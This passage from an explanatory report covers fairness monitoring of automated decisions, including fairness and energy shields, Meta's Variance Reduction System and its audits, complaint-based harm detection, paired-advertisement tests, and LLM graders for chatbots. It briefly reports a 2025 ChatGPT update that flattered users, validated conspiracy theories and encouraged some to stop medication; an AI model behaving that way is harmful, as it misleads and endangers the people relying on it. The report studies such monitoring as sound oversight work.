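This is an extreme case, constructed from a formula in *Fairness Shields*. The overall gap is large because most of group A applied when the company accepted nearly everyone, and most of group B applied when it accepted almost no one. A dynamic shield avoids such a gap by recalculating at the start of each period, using the whole history of decisions. In simulations of ten periods of 50 decisions, dynamic shields stayed within the limit in every run. Repeating the same simple shield in each period did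 so in 96% of runs for statistical parity and in every run for equal opportunity.

A drawback of using the whole history is that a dynamic shield may let a gap between groups in one period offset an opposite gap in another. In an example from *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on such systems, the acceptance rate in the first 1,000 decisions is 50% for group A and 35% for group B. The shield would then allow rates of 50% and 72% in the next 1,000. The totals look balanced, but someone from group A who applied in the second period might reasonably object.

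### Gentler corrections

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, try to make corrections less abrupt. In their example, two companies bid the same amount on an advertising platform, so each should get about half of the ads. A simple shield does nothing while company A's share stays between 40% and 60%, then overrides any decision that would take it outside. An energy shield can step in earlier, but only some of the time. If company A has had too few ads and company B wins the next one, the shield may give that ad to A instead. One formula of the kind they propose is

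chance of a change = 1 − e^(−σ × (share − 0.5)²),

where σ sets the strength. Suppose the platform would give company A 30% of the ads if left alone. With σ = 10, A's share would eventually settle at about 39%, and the shield would change about 9% of all decisions. With σ = 100, it would settle at about 45%, with 15% of decisions changed. It would not reach 50%, because the correction fades to nothing there.

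A suitable energy shield provably keeps the share within a tolerated range with high probability and brings it into a narrower range in the long run. The proofs assume that the system stays the same, and retraining it weakens the guarantees. Leaving corrections to chance is probably harmless for advertisements, but a welfare claimant who asks why the office is investigating her is unlikely to be satisfied with the answer that a random number reversed the model's decision.

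These enforcers also use a person's group to change her result, which raises the legal problem described earlier for group-specific thresholds. Cano and colleagues suggest that where experts make the final decision, a shield could correct the AI's recommendation before the experts see it. But the guarantee would then no longer cover the final decisions, because experts can reject the recommendation. The Joint Research Centre's professionals disagreed with their AI's recommendations almost half the time.

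Automatic correction is easier to defend when a system makes a huge number of decisions, each decision matters little, and no person would have reviewed them. Online advertising is one such case, and Meta has used automatic correction there since January 2023.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, but Meta's algorithms select which members of it see the advertisement, partly by predicting who will find it relevant. In June 2022, the US government sued Meta, alleging that this process violated the Fair Housing Act by discriminating in housing advertisements. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* (2023), the complaint alleged that the predictions used characteristics such as sex and race, so that the people who saw a housing advertisement differed by sex and race from those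 eligible to see it.

The court approved a settlement on June 27, 2022, and the U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, lists the terms. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum available. For housing advertisements, it stopped using a tool that found people similar to a chosen set of users, and agreed not to offer targeting options related to protected characteristics. It also had to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

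VRS compares two shares for each group. Both count impressions, meaning occasions on which a user is shown an advertisement:

- eligible ratio: of all the impressions that the advertiser's eligible audience received from any advertiser in the past 30 days, the share that went to the group
- delivery ratio: of all the impressions of this particular advertisement, the share that went to the group

The "variance" is half the sum of the differences between them, ignoring plus and minus signs:

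variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, but men receive 0.4 of the impressions and women 0.6, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 0.1. Moving 10% of all impressions from women to men would reduce it to zero. Meta calculates the variance separately for sex, which users report, and for race, which Meta estimates from surnames and postal areas.

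VRS uses the advertiser's own audience as its baseline. If a landlord chooses an audience that is 90% white, VRS tries to deliver the advertisement to an audience that is about 90% white.

To change who sees an advertisement, VRS adjusts bids. Whenever Meta has space to fill, it runs an auction in which each advertisement gets a score:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose a housing advertisement has a bid of 5, an action rate of 2% and a quality score of 0.02, for a total of 0.12. It would lose to a rival with a total of 0.13, but if VRS multiplies its bid by 1.2, its total rises to 0.14 and it wins.

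VRS uses a machine learning model to decide whether to raise or lower a bid. The model uses the latest variance measurement and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's recorded sex or estimated race. Unlike a fairness shield, VRS therefore doesn't apply an explicit rule for each group, but it can only work if the summary contains information that correlates with group membership.

### What the reviewer verified

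The settlement set targets for coverage, the share of housing advertisements whose variance stays within 5 or 10 percentage points, so not every advertisement had to have a low variance. The consulting firm Guidehouse checks the results every four months. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, and the Justice Department accepted the choice.

The coverage figures for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions come from three Guidehouse reports: *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and its later editions of March 2024 and October 2024. The full targets applied in the last two periods.

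| Variance within | First target | Jan–Apr 2023 | Full target | Sep–Dec 2023 | May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points, sex | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| 5 points, sex | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| 10 points, estimated race | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| 5 points, estimated race | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in all three periods, and its results improved. But in the last period, about one in seven of these advertisements still had a variance by race above 10 points.

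Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly in each case. This mostly confirms the arithmetic, because Guidehouse started from totals that Meta had supplied for each advertisement. To examine the steps that produced those totals, Guidehouse invented a set of users and advertisements and compared Meta's processing of them with its own.

To protect privacy, Meta adds random noise to its counts by race, and these tests showed how much the noise can distort the measurements. In the test data for the 2023 report, 54.2% of advertisements had a variance within 5 points without the noise, compared with an average of 32.9% with it. For one advertisement, the measured variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% over 30 runs on the same data. The noise usually made Meta's coverage look worse, so it probably didn't hide a failure to meet the targets. But VRS also uses noisy counts to adjust bids, so it may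 correct some advertisements that don't need it.

The review also led to the discovery of a sampling fault. Meta estimates each eligible audience from a sample, normally of 6,000 users, but in data from late 2023 only 73.2% of samples had the full number requested. Guidehouse considered 385 users sufficient because a sample of that size has a margin of error of 5 points, compared with about 1.3 for a sample of 6,000. This seems generous, since one of the limits being tested is itself 5 points. However, Guidehouse calculated how far the smallest samples could have inflated coverage and found that Meta would still have met its targets.

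### An outside test

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) as ordinary advertisers, without help from Meta. They ran each advertisement twice and declared only one version as housing, which turns VRS on. Because Meta may reject undeclared housing advertisements, they advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services instead.

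The researchers drew their audiences from North Carolina's voter list, which records race, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta reports the region of the people who see an advertisement but not their race, so the researchers included only Black voters from some regions and only white voters from others. Each version ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions. There were 36 pairs, half for race and half for gender.

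VRS did what the settlement required. In all 18 pairs, the variance by race was above 10 points without VRS and below 10 points with it, including 15 pairs where it fell below 5. The variance by gender was already below 5 points without VRS for 15 of the 18 advertisements, so there was less to correct.

The researchers had to estimate the eligible ratios, so they averaged the delivery ratios of the advertisements with VRS. This is somewhat circular, because it assumes that VRS works. But they also checked how many people on their lists Meta had matched to real accounts. That gave almost the same proportions (43% Black users, compared with an estimate of 42%), so the result is probably sound.

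With the VRS correction, an advertisement reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.0%. In four of six tests with the hair product, both groups being compared saw the advertisement less often. Philosophers and lawyers call this levelling down, because it creates equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off. For a housing advertisement, levelling down would mean that fewer people of every race hear about a vacant flat.

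Meta has also voluntarily applied VRS to employment and credit advertisements, but the effect there was much weaker. The audience for the hair product advertisement was 60–65% Black without VRS and 43–44% Black when the advertisement was declared as housing. When it was declared as employment or credit, the audience was still 55–60% Black, and the variance stayed above 10 points. This part of the study used only one advertisement with three audiences, so it can't establish how VRS treats employment advertisements in general, but it does show that Meta did not apply the housing standard to all of them.

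### Gaps in the metric, and a simpler method

Imana and colleagues also found ways for a platform to meet the settlement's targets without helping many people. One works because variance is calculated from impressions instead of individuals. If the eligible audience has equal numbers of men and women, a platform can show an advertisement once each to 100 men and 100 times to the same woman and still have a variance of zero. The researchers recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see an advertisement.

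The coverage figure also gives every advertisement the same weight, so a platform could concentrate on small campaigns and leave the largest ones uncorrected. The 81% target for race lets a platform ignore 19% of advertisements. The researchers examined about 33,000 political advertisements from Meta's public library, with 1.3 billion impressions. The largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of impressions, whereas a random 19% would account for about 19%.

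This calculation assumes that housing campaigns vary in size as political ones do, and it does not show that Meta has favoured small campaigns. Guidehouse could check whether Meta has, since it receives the impression counts for each advertisement. The researchers suggest separate targets for large and small campaigns.

An alternative to VRS is to split the budget, replacing one $20 campaign that uses VRS with four $5 campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In 36 comparisons, the split campaigns nearly always reached more people in each group, at a lower cost per person. At least part of the extra cost of VRS therefore comes from Meta's design rather than from balancing delivery.

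Splitting the budget is also much easier to explain to an advertiser than a learned bid multiplier. However, an equal budget doesn't guarantee an equal number of impressions, because some groups cost more to reach. The settlement also bars Meta from offering housing advertisers the kind of targeting this method needs, so Meta would have to split budgets itself using its own estimates of race. That would use race more explicitly than VRS does, and might be harder to defend in court.

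### Meta's account, and the end of court oversight

*An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) presents VRS as a successful way to bring an ad's actual audience closer to its eligible one while protecting users' privacy. Meta launched it for American employment and credit ads in 2023 and announced a launch in Canada for housing and employment ads. Austin, Meta's vice president of civil rights, acknowledges that methods for fairness in advertising are still developing but argues that the company can't wait for consensus. She doesn't discuss what VRS costs advertisers or how many people they reach.

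The Justice Department was also satisfied with the design, concluding in January 2023 that VRS would substantially reduce the differences between eligible and actual audiences. It noted that Meta had never before been under court oversight for its advertising system.

That oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026. It is unclear whether Meta has kept VRS running since then, and to what standard. Meta promised to publish further reports in its post but has not updated it since December 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice last updated its page on the case in January 2025, and the latest Guidehouse report listed there is from 2024. The department has since retreated from disparate impact in other areas, which makes new federal pressure on Meta less likely.

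Outsiders could test whether Meta's correction still works by repeating the paired campaigns. Rerunning the 18 pairs that tested for racial skew would cost about $720 at the original budgets. If advertisements declared as housing now reach audiences as skewed as undeclared ones, Meta has probably weakened the correction or switched it off.

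## How are risks found that no metric was written for?

A runtime monitor checks only the properties that someone has specified. Meta built its Variance Reduction System for housing advertisements because a settlement with the US government required it. The settlement didn't cover job advertisements in Europe, where a campaign group discovered that Facebook was showing some of them almost entirely to one sex. Before an engineer can write a metric for a risk, somebody has to find the risk by thinking ahead, listening to complaints or testing the system from outside.

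### Listing who could be hurt, and how

An ethical matrix is a table with a row for each group of people with a stake in a system and a column for each kind of concern. Ben Mepham devised the original for bioethics. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* recommends a version for algorithms, which O'Neil and Gunn described in 2020. A team uses the matrix to work out who might get hurt in one use of a system, and then how to monitor for that harm.

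Hasan and colleagues give the example of a hiring tool that reads résumés, extracts each applicant's qualifications and ranks applicants for recruiters. If a company used such a tool, a first draft of its matrix might look like this.

| | Accuracy | Equal treatment | Explanation and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | The software misreads an unusual layout and ranks a qualified person last | School names or hobbies act as stand-ins for race or class | A rejected applicant can't get a mistake corrected while the job is open |
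| Applicants returning from a career break | Older but relevant experience counts for nothing | Most of them may be women | Nobody tells them that the break lowered their rank |
| Recruiters | Strong candidates never appear on their list | They take the blame for a gap they can't see | They can't explain a ranking to an applicant |
| Employer | Vacancies stay open longer | Rejected applicants sue | It can't justify the ranking in court |

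The company can monitor misread layouts by logging how much work history the software extracts from each résumé. Suppose it extracts nothing from 20 of 1,000 résumés. The overall failure rate is 2%, but if 18 of the failures are among the 60 résumés with two columns, the rate for that layout is 30%. An alarm set at 5% for each layout would catch this without data on race or sex, and the company wouldn't have to wait for an outcome.

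For the cell about correcting mistakes, the company should monitor the share of replies that recruiters send while the job is still open, rather than their average reply time. Suppose 40 applicants report a mistake and all get a reply within ten days, but 28 of the replies arrive after the company has filled the job. Only 12 applicants (30%) got an answer that could still help them, even though the average reply time looks acceptable.

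Someone still has to set the limit for each alarm. The same article describes draft insurance rules in Colorado that treated a gap in approval rates as substantial if it was above 5 percentage points. Other cells can't be turned into numbers. For example, an employer's managers and lawyers, and perhaps a court, have to decide whether it may rank people partly by their hobbies.

The matrix above also has an obvious weakness because nobody consulted any applicants. MIT Sloan Management Review calls one of its own examples a thought experiment for this reason, and says a real matrix requires interviews with people from each group.

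### Catalogues of known risks

A risk taxonomy is a classified list of things that can go wrong with a technology. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) presents IBM's taxonomy, which was prompted by the spread of generative AI. It sorts risks by whether they come from a model's inputs, operation or outputs, or from something non-technical. Each entry describes a risk, explains why it matters, gives a public example if there is one, and names related entries in other taxonomies, such as the one from the US standards agency NIST. Companion software uses a language model to pick out the entries relevant to a particular use and suggests detectors or other precautions.

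The Atlas draws on earlier research, real incidents and expert opinion, so it is useful for reminding a team of problems that others have already had. It covers fairness, as any catalogue will, but is much less likely to reveal a problem peculiar to one workplace, such as the company's recruiters replying after the job has gone. IBM reports that businesses use the Atlas to start conversations about risk, which seems sensible. The paper doesn't test whether teams that consult the Atlas find more risks than teams that don't. A team could fill in its matrix before reading a catalogue, so that the catalogue's categories don't limit its thinking, and then use the catalogue to check what it had forgotten.

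### Lessons from real assessments

Hasan and colleagues list possible harms by first reading academic papers and news reports about similar technology, then interviewing customers, designers, support staff and others. They found that harm to users often came from misunderstandings that clear communication at the right moment could have prevented. A fairness metric calculated from the model's outputs would not have detected this kind of harm.

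They also learned to revise the list of stakeholders as they went. If tests show that a self-driving car is bad at recognising small bodies, for instance, children belong on the list even if nobody thought of them at the start. Assessments can miss serious risks when departments don't cooperate, and the advice may have no effect if the client isn't committed to acting on it.

Once the assessors and the client have agreed what the bias tests will cover, the assessors don't change the scope. This gives the tests some independence, but a risk found during testing may have to wait for the next assessment.

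It is hard to judge how well this works. Confidentiality agreements prevent the team from describing real cases, and the article doesn't report how many of the harms they predicted later happened, or how many harms they missed. The team also works for BABL AI, a consultancy that sells such assessments.

### What people report

People affected by a system's decisions notice problems that its developers didn't foresee. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT about a week after users began complaining online that it validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that this fault was unusually easy to spot from social media. It affected all kinds of users, and the examples were funny or shocking enough to share. Complaints about a fault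 that affects a few hundred benefit claimants are unlikely to spread like that.

The paper proposes permanent systems that collect reports about one product and analyse them together. Incident databases mostly don't do this, because they collect news stories about many different systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American regulator, doesn't do this with its complaint database either. It forwards each complaint to the company concerned. Academics have found worrying trends in those complaints, but according to the paper, no enforcement action or legislation is known to have come from patterns in them.

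Pooled reports have had more effect elsewhere. In 2020 and 2021, the Mozilla Foundation gathered reports through a browser extension and found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of the videos people regretted seeing. Non-English speakers were the worst affected. FairFare, which pools data on ride-hailing drivers' pay, has helped drivers to organise and has influenced legislation.

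### Testing whether complaints come disproportionately from one group

Suppose group B makes up 20% of welfare claimants but sends 35% of the complaints about needless investigations, which is 1.75 times its share. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, work out what an office can conclude from this. By Bayes' rule,

share of complaints / share of claimants = relative harm × relative reporting.

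Relative harm is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative reporting is the number of complaints the group sends per case of harm, divided by the same figure for everyone. Group B's complaint rate is 1.75 times the average. If the group sends at most 1.25 times as many complaints per case as claimants in general, its rate of harm must be at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4, times the average. If it might send twice as many, the lower limit falls to 0.875 times the average, and the complaints don't show that group B is harmed more than average.

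The method therefore assumes a limit on how much any group over-reports, which the office can't confirm from the complaints alone. The office must also know each group's share of the population. The basic version assumes that complaints arrive independently from a mix that doesn't change, though the researchers explain how to relax this.

To run the test as complaints come in, they adapt the betting method described earlier. After each complaint, the sceptic multiplies her wealth by

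1 + λ × (X − β × q),

where X is 1 if the complaint comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, q is the group's share of the population, β is the degree of overrepresentation the office is prepared to overlook, and λ is her stake, between 0 and 1. With q = 0.2, β = 1.2 and a stake of 0.5, a complaint from group B raises her wealth by 38% and any other complaint lowers it by 12%.

If 35% of complaints come from group B, the bettor's wealth typically grows by about 3% per complaint. An office that accepts a 10% risk of a false alarm waits until her wealth reaches 10, which takes about 80 complaints. If the office tests 115 groups at once, her wealth must reach 1,150, which takes only about 240 complaints. The office doesn't need a log of decisions or outcomes, and complainants can report their own group. If two groups are overrepresented by the same factor, the test tends to find the larger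 one first.

### Vaccines and mortgages

The researchers first tried the method on real reports about vaccines rather than algorithms. They used VAERS, a US government database that collects reports of suspected vaccine side effects from patients, health workers and manufacturers. They replayed the 2021 reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination, and tested 29 groups defined by age and sex.

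Here they assumed that unaffected people in any group would file reports at no more than twice the population's average rate. Under that assumption, a group with more than twice its expected share of reports must include some real cases. They did not try to estimate relative harm. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on March 23, after 61 reports, and males aged 12 to 17 on May 8, after 241. The studies that identified young men as the most affected group came later.

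This result makes the method look a little better than it is, because the researchers already knew which side effect to look for, myocarditis. In early 2021, somebody would have had to pick it out from doctors' case reports. The official figures also didn't combine age and sex, so the researchers had to estimate the number of vaccinated young men by multiplying the share of young people by the share of men.

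Their second experiment used American mortgage applications to three large lenders in 2019, with 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. They counted applicants as harmed if the lender refused them a loan despite a healthy level of debt for their income. There were no complaints to study, so they simulated who would report a refusal. The table gives the betting test's average results over 100 random orderings of the reports. "Harm" is the true rate of harm in the first group flagged, relative to the average.

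| Who reports a refusal | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | Harm | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy debts | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with unhealthy debts | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

(In the case that took longest, one of the 100 runs hadn't raised an alarm after 40,000 reports.)

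The test found groups with a high rate of harm even when most of the complaints were about refusals that didn't count as harm. It may be sensible to start with a low β and raise it later, which the method allows without increasing the risk of a false alarm. A quicker test whose guarantee holds only for large samples did less well. With β at 1.6 and complaints mostly from people with unhealthy debts, the first group it flagged had an average rate of harm of only 1.05, barely worse than anyone else's.

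But this measure of harm has the same weakness as Amsterdam's false positive share. It counts refused applicants with healthy debts as a share of all applicants in the group. Suppose 80% of applicants in one group have healthy debts and the lender refuses 10% of them, so the rate is 8%. In another group, 40% have healthy debts and the lender refuses 15% of them, so the rate is 6%. The test would flag the first group, even though an applicant with healthy debts is more likely to be refused in the second. To avoid this, the office could use only complaints from applicants with healthy debts, and compare each group's share of those complaints with its share of applicants with healthy debts.

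### Who doesn't complain

Reporting bias is a difference between the people who report harm and the people who suffer it. Some people don't know that they can complain, find the form too much trouble, or don't expect complaining to help. In Michigan, few people appealed, although most of the fraud findings were wrong. People may also organise a flood of complaints to damage a company.

The mathematics above accounts for over-reporting but is little help with under-reporting. If group B sends half as many complaints per case of harm as everyone else, it must suffer harm at twice the average rate just to send its proportional share of complaints. An office that receives no excess of complaints from a group therefore can't conclude that the group suffers no excess of harm. The office can investigate a random sample of complaints to learn how many are justified, but to find out who stays silent,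 it has to contact people who haven't complained.

Some harms also leave their victims with nothing to report. A woman who never sees a job advertisement doesn't know that she missed it.

### Two advertisements that differ in one respect

An outsider can test for this kind of hidden harm by buying advertisements. A single advertisement that reaches mostly men doesn't prove much, because more men may have been online that day, other advertisers may have paid more to reach women, or fewer women may have had the right qualifications.

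In the paired-advertisement method, the tester runs two job advertisements at the same time, with the same budget and intended audience, for jobs that require the same qualifications. One employer already has a mostly male workforce and the other a mostly female one. If the platform shows the first employer's advertisement to more men and the second's to more women, neither the qualifications nor the number of men online can explain the difference.

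Researchers at the University of Southern California ran advertisements on Facebook for real vacancies in fields including software engineering, sales and food delivery, The Intercept (2021) reported. Facebook showed the advertisements for companies with disproportionately male workforces to more men, and those for companies with disproportionately female workforces to more women.

Chance matters less here than in a small welfare office, because impressions are cheap enough to buy in large numbers. If each advertisement gets 1,500 independent impressions, chance alone will rarely produce a gap of more than about 3.6 percentage points. The later outside test of Meta's housing system also relied on pairs.

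### Facebook's job advertisements in Europe

Global Witness, a campaign group based in Britain, ran a simpler test. It posted advertisements for real jobs, first in the UK and later in five more countries. *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) reports that the group specified only that viewers in France and the Netherlands should be adults who lived there or had recently been there. The group also had to choose an objective, and chose to reach the people most likely to click on the link. Facebook's algorithm then decided which of these adults saw each advertisement.

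These figures are the shares of viewers who were men or women. The UK figures come from Global Witness, the French and most of the Dutch figures from a 2023 press release published by Ekklesia, and the Dutch data on mechanics from the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira.

| | Shown mostly to men | Shown mostly to women |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2021 | mechanic 96%, pilot 75% | nursery nurse 95%, psychologist 77% |
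| Netherlands, 2023 | mechanic 96%, chef 79% | receptionist 97% |
| France, 2023 | pilot 75% | psychologist 88% |

The pattern didn't hold in every country. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes a CNN report that women made up only 39% of those who saw the psychologist advertisement in India, and that the pilot advertisement reached a more balanced audience in South Africa.

Global Witness compared different jobs, so its results are weaker evidence about the cause than a paired test would be. Facebook having more users of one sex can't explain the results, because the same settings in the same country produced an audience of 97% women for one job and 96% men for another. But the results can't separate the algorithm's contribution from differences in what men and women click on.

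The algorithm can greatly exaggerate such differences. Suppose a platform has equal numbers of women and men, and 3% of the women and 2% of the men would click on a receptionist advertisement. Men would make up 40% of the interested people, but a system that spent the whole budget on the people most likely to click would show the advertisement only to women. The employer might never find out. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination*, which describes a similar experiment on Facebook and Google, warns that advertisers who use these systems could be breaking the law.

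### What the equality bodies decided

On June 12, 2023, Global Witness and women's rights organisations complained to the equality bodies of France and the Netherlands. On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by gender when showing job advertisements to Dutch users.

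The complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, summarise the reasoning. Showing job advertisements is a service under Dutch equal treatment law, so Meta must not discriminate in providing it. Global Witness's research was enough to create a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. The lack of pairs didn't defeat the case because Global Witness only had to present enough evidence to require an answer from Meta, not prove how the algorithm worked.

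According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, Meta acknowledged that gender data can form part of the algorithm. It did not refute the argument that this could promote stereotyping, since the algorithm learns from what users click on. The institute also held that Meta has a duty of care to monitor how far its algorithm stereotypes and to take measures to neutralise the effect. Meta had not shown that it was doing so.

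On October 10, 2025, France's Defender of Rights also found that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender", as translated in HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*, and classified this as indirect discrimination. According to Reuters, the Defender recommended that Meta's Irish and French companies ensure job advertisements are non-discriminatory, and set a three-month deadline. Neither the French decision nor the Dutch institute's opinions are legally binding, so they don't force Meta to change anything.

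Meta publicly rejected the French ruling, as Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reported. Its fullest answer to the evidence came in 2023, when a spokesperson said that Meta restricts how advertisers can target job, housing and credit advertisements, and doesn't let them target these by gender. This doesn't address the complaint, because the skew appeared even though Global Witness hadn't targeted anyone by gender.

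Now that outsiders have found the problem, Meta could measure it with tools it already has. If half of the eligible audience are women, an advertisement whose viewers are 97% women has a variance of 47 points, far above the 5 and 10 points in the American housing settlement.

### Speed, coverage and cost

| Method | Speed | What it can find | Access needed | Who bears the cost of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
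| Ethical matrix | Before launch | Harms that the participants can imagine | Staff, affected people and details of the use | The deployer, and the people who give up time for interviews |
| Risk taxonomy | Before launch | Kinds of harm already known elsewhere | A description of the system | Mostly the deployer |
| Complaint analysis | After dozens to thousands of complaints | Harms that people notice and report | Complaints and the size of each group | The people harmed, then whoever runs the database |
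| Outside testing | Days for a test, often years for a remedy | Hidden harms, but only in the cases tested | An ordinary customer account | Charities, universities or newsrooms, and the people affected in the meantime |

Global Witness ran its French and Dutch advertisements over two-day periods. The Dutch decision came 20 months after the complaint and the French one almost 28 months after, and people kept looking for work on Facebook during that time. A company that found the same skew itself could start to correct it within days.

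A deployer that runs its own complaints desk can act on complaints quickly, but it can also keep an embarrassing pattern to itself. An independent organisation is more likely to publish what it finds, but it usually knows little about the system beyond what people report, and it may run out of money. In their paper on aggregated reporting, Dai and colleagues mention UberCheats, a browser extension for this kind of outside scrutiny that was praised but no longer exists. Laws that require companies to report serious incidents shift some of the cost back to them, but only for harms a company has recognised.

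## How does monitoring work for chatbots and agents, whose outputs are open-ended?

Suppose the welfare office puts a chatbot on its website. One claimant asks whether she can keep her benefits if she moves in with her sister, and another wants help with a letter of complaint. If the chatbot wrongly tells the first claimant that she would lose all her benefits, she may stay where she is. She won't complain, because she doesn't know the answer was wrong. To find such mistakes, the office needs a monitor that reads the conversations.

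The group monitors described earlier are hard to apply to chatbots. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) point out in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* that statistical parity applies only when a system makes a classification decision, such as flag or no flag. Many users never mention their sex or ethnicity. There is often no single correct answer to compare with, since two good letters of complaint can differ in every sentence. A chatbot may also answer the same question differently when asked twice, so a difference between two users' answers can be due to chance.

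### From conversations to a rate

The usual solution is to have one language model grade another. The office would take a random sample of conversations, remove names and other personal details, and have the grading model assess each one against a written rubric. One question in the rubric might be whether the chatbot told a user they were ineligible for a benefit before asking for the facts that determine eligibility. Staff would grade some of the same conversations to see how often the model is wrong. The office would then estimate how common the problem is.

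Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI studied 1.1 million messages from ChatGPT subscribers. They removed personal information, used only data for which OpenAI permitted such analysis, and had a language model read the messages so that people would mostly see statistics. The people who checked the model's grading saw only conversations from two public collections. This protects users, but the check measures how well the model grades public conversations, which may differ from private ones.

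### When the harm is rare, most flags are wrong

Suppose the chatbot gives harmful advice in 0.1% of a million conversations. The grader catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| No flag | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 8% of the flags are right. An office that reported the share of conversations with a flag, 1.09%, would overstate the problem about elevenfold. If it knows the grader's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR), it can correct the figure:

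true rate = (share with a flag − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In this example, the formula gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), or 0.1%. But the result is very sensitive to the false positive rate. If that rate is really 1.1% and the office believes it is 1%, the formula gives 0.21%, about twice the correct figure. To estimate the false positive rate to within 0.1 percentage points, staff would have to read about 38,000 harmless conversations.

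The same problem makes it hard to detect a change. If harmful advice became twice as common, the number of flags would rise by only 8%. A rise in the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%, perhaps because people had started asking about a new benefit, would add slightly more flags than that. Replacing the grader with a newer model can have a similar effect, so an office that switches should run the old and new graders on the same conversations for a while.

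Reading a random sample of the flags is usually more efficient. If staff read 500 and found 41 real cases, the office could estimate that its flags included roughly 650 to 1,200 harmful conversations, without knowing the false positive rate. That estimate doesn't include the 100 cases that the grader missed. Staff would have to read about 10,000 unflagged conversations to find one of those.

Another grader can also check the first one's flags. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 89% of the flags it confirmed would be correct. But two graders built on the same model probably share many of their mistakes, so the real figure would be lower.

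### Do users' names change the answers?

Eloundou and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT treated users differently because of their names, which it could access in about 15% of chats at the time. They took the first message of each real conversation and had the model answer it again as if the user had a name typical of women or of men. Assigning a name supplies the missing group label, much as an engineer can change the sex on a job applicant's file and rerun the model.

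The grader, GPT-4o, then compared pairs of answers. One message asked for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If a woman gets ideas for teaching and a man gets ideas for engineering, the pair may fit a harmful stereotype. But if the model picks one of the two meanings at random for everyone, this still happens in 25% of pairs, and the reverse happens in another 25%. The researchers therefore subtracted one from the other:

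net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share that fit its reverse

On a random sample of English chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for each of the six models tested. It was higher when the model had more freedom. On requests to write a story, the rate was above 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The quality of answers did not differ significantly by gender or race. The rates were about twice as high when ChatGPT had stored the name in its memory feature as when the user had entered it in a profile, so the result also depended on the software around the model.

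Subtracting the reverse rate also removes much of the grader's error, which is why a study like this can measure something so rare. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 1% of a million pairs. If it isn't shown which answer went to whom, about 5,000 of these false flags will point each way, and chance will rarely make the two counts differ by more than about 200, or 0.02 percentage points. A net rate of 0.1% would be clearly visible. The errors don't cancel when answers differ by name in a harmless way that the grader flags as harmful, for instance if women get more stories with heroines.

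The researchers had to hide the names from the grader. When they first showed it which answer belonged to which group, it classified nearly any difference as a harmful stereotype. It often did so again after they swapped the labels, so its judgments contradicted each other.

The study has a large gap because it changes only the user's name, while real users also differ in what they ask and how they write. Eloundou and colleagues cite research by Poole-Dayan and others, who found that GPT-4 gave less accurate answers to people with less education or weaker English. A chatbot with that fault could still pass the name test. The researchers also had to stop at the first message, because a different first answer would have changed what the user wrote next.

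### How far can a grader's judgment be trusted?

To check the grader, the researchers asked a diverse group of paid raters to judge some of the same pairs. A correlation of 1 between the grader's ratings and the raters' average would mean that the two rose and fell exactly in step, and 0 would mean no relationship. The researchers also tried other companies' models as graders.

| Grader | Gender | Asian–white | Black–white | Hispanic–white |
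|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
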